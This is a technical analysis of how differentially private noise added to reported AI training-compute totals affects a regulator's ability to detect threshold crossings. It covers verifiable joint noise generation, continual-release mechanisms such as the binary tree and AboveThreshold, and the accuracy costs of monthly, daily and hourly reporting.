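At 10^25 FLOP, hiding a day's job on 1,000 chips widens the EU's undecided range by about 8 per cent. Hiding a day of the whole cluster's work makes the report almost useless for showing that a model is below the threshold. Even without the margin, the reported total would have to be below about −2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is possible only because Laplace noise can be negative.

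At a threshold of 10^26, noise that hides a full day of the cluster's work leaves a narrower undecided range than the EU margin does. The same amount of noise matters less at a higher threshold, but larger sites need more noise, which partly cancels the benefit. At a site with 200,000 chips, hiding a day's work would add an error of 52 per cent of 10^26.

The noise averages zero and follows a published formula, so the regulator can calculate how often it will cause a mistake. The 30 per cent margin, however, is only the provider's best judgement, and estimates within it could consistently favour the provider.

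### A limit for any kind of noise

If the protected unit is the whole training run, a better way of adding noise cannot solve the problem, because the regulator wants the same information that differential privacy is designed to hide.

Suppose the regulator raises an alarm for certain reports, and does so 5 per cent of the time when no large run has taken place. Differential privacy's guarantee applies to any set of reports, including those that trigger the alarm, so if the run has taken place, the chance of an alarm is at most e^ε times 5 per cent, or 13.6 per cent at an epsilon of 1. The regulator would miss the run at least 86 per cent of the time.

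The definition also applies to the reports that do not raise the alarm. Together the two conditions give the general limit set out by Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, where α is the false-alarm rate:

detection rate ≤ the smaller of e^ε × α and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − α)

With a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a regulator can detect at most 37 per cent of runs at an epsilon of 2. To detect 95 per cent at the same false alarm rate, it needs an epsilon of at least ln 19, or about 2.94. At that epsilon, a report can be 19 times as likely with the run as without it, which is poor protection for a secret. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) also describes the guarantee as a requirement that any test for one person's data either raise many false alarms or miss many true cases.

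Laplace noise usually performs worse than this limit, because its scale depends on the largest run the operator might have to hide. If that largest run is 10^26 FLOP and the actual run used 10^25 FLOP, the alarm rate rises only from 5 to 5.5 per cent.

Government agencies have accepted fairly high epsilons. The US Census Bureau reported 19.61 for the population data it released for redistricting after the 2020 census, with a small additional allowance that makes the number hard to interpret. Terada and colleagues calculate that, for an attacker who accepts 5 per cent false alarms, the guarantee is equivalent to an epsilon of 2.94. By coincidence, this is the level at which a regulator could detect at most 95 per cent of runs. But the Bureau was publishing population statistics, which are useful even if they reveal nothing about any one person, whereas a compute threshold always concerns one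 model.

Protecting whole runs would make more sense for industry statistics. If 100 runs of 10^26 FLOP took place in a year, a regulator could publish their combined total with an error of about 3 per cent while giving each run an epsilon of 1. The total would show how much computing the industry does, but not which models are above a threshold.

### How far apart two totals must be

With a smaller unit, the regulator can distinguish two totals if they are far enough apart. Suppose it wants at most 5 per cent false alarms for the lower total and at most 5 per cent missed cases for the higher one. If the totals differ by k units, group privacy requires k × ε to be at least 2.94, so the gap must be at least roughly 2.94 × sensitivity / ε. At an epsilon of 1, the gap must be at least three whole units.

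The true minimum is higher, because the same alarm rule must also satisfy the guarantee for every total in between. Applying the limit one unit at a time at an epsilon of 1 gives these rates:

| Units above the lower total | Highest possible alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% |
| 3 | 76.8% |
| 4 | 91.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% |

The regulator therefore needs a difference of five units, so the gap must be more than four times the sensitivity. With Laplace noise, the gap must be 4.6 times the sensitivity, so an operator could reduce it only slightly by using another kind of noise. As epsilon gets smaller, the minimum gap for any noise approaches 4.6 × sensitivity / ε, which is the gap required with Laplace noise.

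For a day's job on 1,000 chips, the Laplace gap is 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or about five and a half hours' work by the example cluster. For a day's use of the whole cluster, it is 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, or eleven and a half days' work.

Other forms of privacy might need less noise. *PAC to the Future* (2026) observes that differential privacy can distort small datasets enough to make them hard to use. A report on one model is the smallest possible dataset. The paper discusses an alternative, PAC Privacy, which automatically searches for the least noise that gives enough protection. But no definition of privacy could both hide a run and let the regulator detect it reliably, because if the regulator is right 95 per cent of the time, so is anyone else who sees the report.

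### Lowering the alarm level

If the regulator raises an alarm only when the reported total is above the threshold, it will miss half the models that are exactly at the threshold, because the noise is as likely to be negative as positive. To miss fewer, it can set the alarm level below the threshold. For Laplace noise, the alarm level that misses a share m of these models is:

alarm level = threshold − b × ln(1 / 2m)

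| Share of models at the threshold that escape | Alarm level for 10^25, hiding a day's job on 1,000 chips | Alarm level for 10^26, hiding a day of the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 × 10^25 | 1.00 × 10^26 |
| 5% | 9.80 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| 1% | 9.66 × 10^24 | 8.3 × 10^25 |
| 0.1% | 9.46 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

A lower alarm level causes more false alarms among models just below the threshold. If the regulator sets it to miss 5 per cent, a model of 9.80 × 10^24 FLOP will trigger it half the time, even though the EU presumption does not apply to it. The false-alarm rate falls to 5 per cent or less only for models at or below 9.60 × 10^24 FLOP. In the 10^26 example, the rate falls to 5 per cent at 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

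These drawbacks are modest if few models are close to the threshold, but severe if the noise is large compared with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the operator adds enough noise to hide a day of the whole cluster's computing, and the regulator wants to miss only 5 per cent of models at the threshold. The alarm level then falls to 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP, half a per cent of the threshold. Of 100 models that took 10^24 FLOP each, about 60 would trigger the alarm.

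Errors in the operator's own estimate lower the alarm level further. Under the EU margin, a provider could honestly estimate 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 10^25. Even with the smaller noise, a regulator that wanted to miss only 5 per cent of such models would have to set the alarm at 7.5 × 10^24.

An alarm also reduces privacy if it leads the regulator to ask for exact figures or inspect the site, because the differential privacy guarantee covers only the noisy report. If 60 of 100 small developers have to open their records, the noise will have only delayed disclosure for those 60.

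### Who draws the noise

The calculations so far assume that the noise is random, but an operator that draws its own noise could choose a convenient value. Suppose a model took 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, the noise is scaled to hide a day's job on 1,000 chips, and the alarm level is 9.80 × 10^24 FLOP. Randomly drawn noise would bring the report below the alarm level only 1.6 per cent of the time. A dishonest operator could redraw until the report fell below that level, which would take about 64 attempts on average, or make up a value.

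Biswas and Cormode warn in *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) that a dishonest publisher can use noise to excuse a false figure. An operator that reports an exact total would have to explain why an inspector later found a different one. If the total was supposed to be noisy, the operator can blame the difference on chance, and it can't reveal the noise without revealing the true total.

The larger the noise, the larger the false report an operator can plausibly blame on it. If the noise is scaled to a day's job on 1,000 chips, an error of more than 10^24 FLOP in the operator's favour would occur by chance about once in 200,000 reports, so an inspector would have good reason not to believe that noise caused it. If the noise is scaled to a day's use of the whole cluster, an error that large in the operator's favour would occur in about 40 per cent of reports.

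Research on training models with differential privacy has mostly considered a different kind of cheating. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* lists ways in which a company might use too little noise, or reuse old noise, to get a more accurate model while weakening its users' privacy. An operator reporting its own compute has little reason to do this, because the noise protects its own secrets. A cloud provider reporting on a customer might be less careful, since weak noise would expose the customer's business rather than its own.

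The simplest remedy is for the regulator to collect exact totals and add noise only to what it publishes, as the Census Bureau does. The noise would then not affect the regulator's decision about a threshold. But the noise would not protect the operator from the regulator, or from anyone who obtained the regulator's files.

### Noise that neither side can choose

Biswas and Cormode describe a way for the operator and the regulator to generate noise together, so that the operator can't choose it and the regulator can't see it. It relies on commitments, which are codes that fix a secret value without revealing it. For one operator, the method works as follows:

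1. The operator picks a long list of secret bits, each 0 or 1, and sends the regulator a commitment to each.
2. It proves that every commitment contains a 0 or a 1, without showing which.
3. The two sides toss a public coin for each bit. Each side commits to a random number before either reveals its own, so neither can control the result.
4. Wherever the coin shows 1, the operator flips its secret bit.
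5. The operator adds the resulting bits to the true total and sends the sum.
6. The regulator combines the commitments and checks that they match the sum.

The operator can't influence the noise because it fixes its bits before it sees the coins. The regulator sees the coins but can't subtract the noise, because the bits are hidden from it. The number of ones follows a bell-shaped distribution around a known average, so the privacy guarantee takes a slightly weaker form than with Laplace noise.

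In a test on a laptop-class processor, one noisy count over a million inputs took about 19 seconds of total computing time, excluding the time to send messages. That would hardly matter for a quarterly report. A smaller ε needs more coins, and the computing time rises with the square of 1/ε, so an ε ten times smaller would take roughly 100 times as long.

The operator learns the noise before it sends the total, so it could abandon the procedure if it disliked the result. Biswas and Cormode don't count this as a security failure, because the other side would notice. A regulator would still need a rule for abandoned attempts, because an operator that could claim a technical fault and start again could keep trying until it got noise that suited it.

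Other researchers have varied this approach. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) discusses taking the public coins from a service run by NIST, the US standards agency, that publishes 512 random bits every minute. Mixing in other sources would keep the coins random as long as one source was honestly run. *VDDP* (2025) develops more efficient methods for data held on several servers, some of which may cheat or work together. For AI data centres, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes joint coin tosses so that two rival states would not need to trust the same processor. It uses the tosses to check network traffic, not to add noise to totals.

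### Fair noise on a false total

Even a perfect proof that the noise is fair does not show that the original total is correct. In Biswas and Cormode's single-operator version, the operator decides which data to include, so it could leave out a training run, add fair noise to the remaining total and pass every check.

The version for several data holders might partly solve this problem. Each holder commits to its figure before the calculation, and the final sum has to include every valid figure. Chips could in principle act as the data holders, each committing to whether it was busy in a given hour. The operator then could not drop a chip from the sum without the regulator noticing. But each chip would need a trustworthy counter that the operator could not alter, and the basic method would give a total of busy chip-hours, not FLOP.

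*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that existing rules provide no independent technical way to verify a reported training total. The signed receipts in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would provide one, and the same hardware could add the noise. Alternatively, Harack and colleagues suggest that a data centre verified by both sides could run calculations on confidential records.

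If either system existed, however, the regulator would have little reason to ask for a noisy total. A system that both sides trusted to calculate the total and add fair noise could also compare the exact total with the threshold and report only whether it was above or below. Noise is therefore most useful where no such system exists, but there the regulator has to trust that the underlying total is correct.

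## Repeated noisy reports: what monthly or daily release costs

A single noisy total sent when training ends arrives too late for a rule like the EU's, which gives a provider two weeks to report after a model passes the threshold. To learn of this during training, a regulator needs either a series of noisy reports or an alarm that goes off near the threshold. Both need more noise than a single report to give the same privacy.

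The calculations below still use the example cluster, an epsilon of 1, and a day's job on 1,000 chips as the unit of protection. One unit is 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP, so the EU threshold is about 116 units. The whole cluster performs 20 units a day.

### Why a running total needs more noise

A single final total has a standard error (the typical size of the noise) of 1.2 per cent of 10^25 FLOP. Publishing a running total every month is harder, because a job done on 1 January raises all 12 month-end totals. Jain and colleagues say the main challenge of repeated release is that each record contributes to many outputs.

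*Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) began the study of this problem with the example of a website where people checked whether they had swine flu. Health officials would want an up-to-date count of cases, but the count should not expose any visitor. Under the basic rule, epsilons add up, so 12 running totals, each with fresh noise and an epsilon of 1, have a combined epsilon of 12.

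To keep the overall epsilon at 1, the operator has to give each monthly report an epsilon of 1/12, which makes the noise 12 times as large. The standard error of each monthly total is then 15 per cent of 10^25 FLOP. With 365 daily reports, the standard error of each daily total is 446 per cent of 10^25 FLOP, or about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Approximate differential privacy is a slightly weaker guarantee that adds a small allowance, delta (δ), for outcomes that break the epsilon limit. With a delta of one in a million, Li and colleagues' formula for adding up epsilons under this guarantee reduces the daily standard error to about 125 per cent, which is still larger than the threshold.

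Reusing the same noise in every report doesn't avoid the drawbacks of frequent release, because anyone could subtract January's running total from February's. The noise would cancel out, leaving February's exact compute.

### Adding up noisy windows

A better method is to publish a separate noisy total for each month and let the regulator add them. The job on 1 January affects only January's figure, so every month can use the full epsilon of 1. Some errors are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. The standard error of the sum therefore grows with the square root of the number of reports, as Perrier and colleagues note for streams of readings in general.

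The sum of twelve monthly totals therefore has a standard error of 4.2 per cent of 10^25 FLOP. The standard error rises to 23 per cent of 10^25 FLOP for 365 daily totals, and would reach 114 per cent for a year of hourly totals. Each hourly total must have as much noise as a daily one, because a job that runs all day changes 24 hourly totals, and those changes add up to the same unit.

### The binary tree mechanism

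Dwork and colleagues and, independently, Chan, Shi and Song (2010), in *Private and Continual Release of Statistics*, proposed the binary tree mechanism, which adds far fewer noisy figures together. The operator publishes noisy totals for single days and for blocks of two days, four days and so on, drawing the noise for each block once. The regulator then adds up the few blocks that exactly cover the period so far.

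Perrier and colleagues illustrate this with eight daily readings, published as eight single-day totals, four two-day totals and two four-day totals. Each day is included in three of these totals, so a one-day job changes three published figures, and each figure needs three times the usual noise. The table compares the resulting standard errors, as shares of 10^25 FLOP, with those from adding up single-day totals.

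| After day | Blocks added | Binary tree | Adding daily totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1–2 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 1–4 | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 | 5.2% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 1–4, 5–8 | 5.2% | 3.5% |

Over eight days the tree is less accurate every time, because three times the noise outweighs the benefit of adding fewer figures. A year of daily reports needs nine block lengths, from one day to 256, and each block has nine times the usual noise. The error is largest on day 255, when the regulator has to add eight blocks. The standard error is then 31 per cent, compared with 23 per cent at the end of the year from adding the daily totals.

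With hourly reports the tree wins. It needs 14 block lengths and at most 13 blocks at a time.

| Standard error as a share of 10^25 FLOP | 12 monthly reports | 365 daily reports | 8,760 hourly reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on each running total | 15% | 446% | 107 times |
| Adding noisy windows, at the end of the year | 4.2% | 23% | 114% |
| Binary tree, at its worst point | 8.5% | 31% | 62% |

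For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, every figure in the table is ten times smaller. The tree starts to outperform simple addition at roughly 1,000 reports, which is almost three years of daily reporting.

Other trees give smaller errors. *Count on Your Elders* (Andersson, Pagh and colleagues, 2024) uses wider blocks and allows subtraction. With blocks of one, nine and 81 days, for example, the total after 80 days is one 81-day block minus one single day, instead of eight nine-day blocks plus eight single days. The operator doesn't have to wait for day 81, because it can add the matching noise values to the true running total. Each day belongs to only three blocks, and the three block lengths cover exactly 364 days. The worst standard error over those 364 days is 12.7 per cent of 10^25 FLOP, a little over half the error from adding daily totals.

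### How slowly the error can grow

For a series of T reports, the largest error of the binary tree mechanism grows in proportion to the square of log T. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2010 that no method's largest error can grow more slowly than log T. For 16 years, nobody knew whether any method could do much better than the binary tree mechanism.

Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026), in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, proved that log-squared growth in error is the best possible under ordinary differential privacy. Harrison and Leeman (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, reached the same result at about the same time and extended it to the average squared error. Both proofs apply even if the operator knows the whole year's figures before it publishes anything.

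Under approximate differential privacy, the error grows more slowly, in proportion to (log T)^1.5 for a series of T reports, if delta stays fixed as T increases. But researchers usually recommend a delta well below 1/T, and Harrison and Leeman show that the advantage then disappears.

These results describe growth rates and leave out constant factors, so simple addition can still beat the binary tree over a year of daily reports. But they do rule out any method that would allow frequent reporting with almost no loss of privacy or accuracy.

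A legal reporting duty also has no natural end, but the tree's noise depends on the total number of reports. In *Private Continual Counting of Unbounded Streams*, Jacobsen and Fawaz (2025) designed a method that does not need this number in advance and whose error grows smoothly. They later corrected a numerical mistake that had made their test software less private than intended. An operator relying on such a method would want someone to check the code as well as the proof.

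### Publishing only when the total has grown

Much of the noise in a daily series comes from days on which little happened. *Differentially Private Data Structures under Continual Observation for Histograms and Related Queries* (Henzinger, Sricharan and Steiner, 2023) describes methods that leave the published figure unchanged until the true one has risen enough to justify an update. For a single count, the error then grows with log²(final count) + log T instead of log² T. This would suit a site that is idle most of the time. It would help little with daily reports from the example cluster, which adds 20 units every working day and would need constant updates.

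Li and colleagues (2026) allow an error in proportion to the total, much as the EU's 30 per cent margin does. The published figure then needs updating only when the total has grown by a fixed percentage. If a model's total compute grows from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, updating the figure at each 30 per cent increase requires 18 updates, however many days that takes.

If the operator divides an epsilon of 1 equally among 18 fresh totals, each has a standard error of 22 per cent of 10^25 FLOP, about the same as the sum of 365 daily totals. The operator also has to use some epsilon to decide when to update, because the timing depends on the secret total.

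Li and colleagues prove their larger gains for harder tasks, such as tracking the largest of many running totals when one record can add to all of them. A regulator might ask a similar question about a site that trains 100 models, but a job there normally counts towards only one model, so the difficulty hardly arises.

They also consider inputs that somebody chooses after seeing earlier reports, which is realistic for an operator that schedules its own jobs. With such inputs, the error stays low for tracking the largest total but not for picking out the smallest.

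### An alarm for the crossing alone

A regulator that cares only about the threshold doesn't need the series at all. The AboveThreshold algorithm, which dates from 2009, gives a one-word answer at each check and stops after the first "above". For a compute threshold it works as follows:

1. Add Laplace noise with a scale of 2/ε units to the threshold, once, and keep the result secret.
2. At each check, add fresh Laplace noise with a scale of 4/ε units to the true running total.
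3. If the noisy total is below the noisy threshold, answer "below" and continue.
4. Otherwise answer "above" and stop.

The privacy loss for the whole sequence is at most ε, whether it lasts for ten checks or ten thousand, because the threshold is noisy and secret. Dwork and colleagues explain that, with fresh noise alone, a long run of "below" answers can reveal a job, since each one is slightly more likely without the job than with it, and those differences multiply over hundreds of checks. With a noisy threshold, one extra job raises every running total by at most one unit, and a threshold one unit higher would have produced the same run of "below" answers. That shift accounts for half of ε, and the final "above" accounts for the other half.

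Li and colleagues give the standard accuracy guarantee. For k checks, with probability 1 − β, every answer is correct to within

α = 8 × (ln k + ln(2/β)) / ε

units of the threshold. With a 5 per cent chance of failure, this gives:

| Checks | Error bound in units | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 49 | 43% | 4.3% |
| 365 | 77 | 66% | 6.6% |
| 8,760 | 102 | 88% | 8.8% |

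With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a year of daily checks therefore guarantees only that the alarm will go off between 3.4 × 10^24 and 1.66 × 10^25 FLOP. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the range is 9.3 × 10^25 to 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP, which the example cluster reaches between days 54 and 62 of a run.

The bound covers the worst case, and the alarm is usually much more accurate than that. Suppose the whole cluster trains one model, which passes 10^25 FLOP late on the sixth day. Based on the noise distributions, the chance of an alarm is about 1 per cent by the end of day five, about 80 per cent by the end of day six and over 99 per cent by the end of day seven. The chance rises this quickly because the cluster adds 20 units a day, while the combined noise in one check has a standard error of only about six.

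Slow runs are harder to time. A run on 800 of the cluster's chips takes about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. Each daily check near the threshold gives the noise another chance to set off the alarm, so it typically sounds about nine units early, or four weeks for this run. A regulator could correct for that by raising the alarm level, which would leave a standard error of about 5 per cent of the threshold. Adding up daily totals for the same run leaves an error of 23 per cent.

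The checks should also stop when development ends, because a finished model that stays at 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP has about a 5 per cent chance of causing a false alarm if the daily checks continue for a year.

No alarm design can stop the required margin from growing with the number of checks. Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries* that even an alarm allowed to go off anywhere between half the threshold and the full threshold needs a margin that grows with log T. Part of that margin is needed because the alarm must answer each day without knowing the next day's data.

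One alarm is enough for one legal threshold. If the operator runs a second alarm for 10^26 FLOP on the same model, their epsilons add up to 2.

### Jobs that last longer than a window

Epsilon depends more on a job's total chip-days than on how long it runs. A one-day job on 1,000 chips that runs from noon to noon changes two daily totals by half a unit each, so its epsilon is still 1. A one-week job on the same chips changes seven daily totals by a whole unit each, so its epsilon is 7. Under approximate differential privacy, the one-week job's delta also grows to about 640 times its original value.

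Reporting monthly or only once would not help, because the job would still add seven units to the published figures. The operator would have to decide in advance to protect week-long jobs and make the noise seven times as large. The standard error after a year would then be 30 per cent of 10^25 FLOP for monthly totals and 163 per cent for daily totals. The alarm's guaranteed error for daily checks would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

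An operator could make frequent reports look far more accurate by shrinking the amount of work the noise hides along with the reporting window. Suppose it publishes hourly totals with enough noise to hide one hour's work on 1,000 chips. Over a year, the sum of those totals has a standard error of only 4.8 per cent of 10^25 FLOP. Epsilon is still 1 for an hour's work, but a day-long job on 1,000 chips spans 24 hourly totals, so its epsilon is 24.

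### Sending the same total twice

An unchanged total can still leak if the operator reports it again with fresh noise. Averaging 12 such reports reduces the standard error from 1.2 to 0.35 per cent of 10^25 FLOP, and the overall epsilon rises to 12. This could easily happen by accident if several authorities each ask for the same model's total, receive a figure with separately drawn noise and later compare their figures.

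As with yes-or-no answers from sealed hardware, the remedy is to store the first noisy figure and send it to everybody. Corrections need more care, because if the operator adds an omitted job to the stored figure, the difference between the two reports is exactly the size of that job.

### Which window and unit still locate the crossing

When a regulator sums noisy reports, the error in the total grows with the number of reporting windows the run has covered, so a run that reaches the threshold quickly accumulates little noise. On the example cluster, a run passes 10^26 FLOP on day 58. The table gives the standard error of the run's total on that day, expressed in days of the cluster's work.

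| Window | Noise hides a day's job on 1,000 chips | Noise hides a day of the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 2.6 days | 132 days |
| Day | 0.5 days | 27 days |
| 30 days | 0.1 days | 5 days |
| 90 days | 0.07 days | 3.5 days |

With the smaller unit, daily reports are about the best choice. They locate the crossing to within about a day either way, 95 per cent of the time. Hourly reports are worse because the extra noise outweighs the benefit of finer timing. Monthly reports have less noise, but the regulator has to wait for the month to end.

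Daily reports can also show when a model's training compute crosses the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The running total would first exceed it on the correct day, the sixth, about nine times in ten. This assumes either that the totals are labelled by model or that the site trains nothing else.

As in a single report, this noise hides only small jobs. If the whole cluster stood idle for a day, the reported total would fall by 20 units, far more than the standard error of 1.4.

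If the added noise must hide a day of the whole cluster's work, daily reports are unworkable, but monthly reports can still show roughly when a run crosses 10^26 FLOP. The reported running total would almost certainly be below the threshold on day 30 and would be above it about 70 per cent of the time on day 60. If the run continued, the total would almost certainly be above the threshold on day 90. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even a single report would be too noisy, so no reporting window works under this requirement.

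An error as large as the EU's 30 per cent margin would shift the apparent date of crossing 10^26 FLOP by about two weeks or more, far more than the noise in a daily series that protects jobs on 1,000 chips would.
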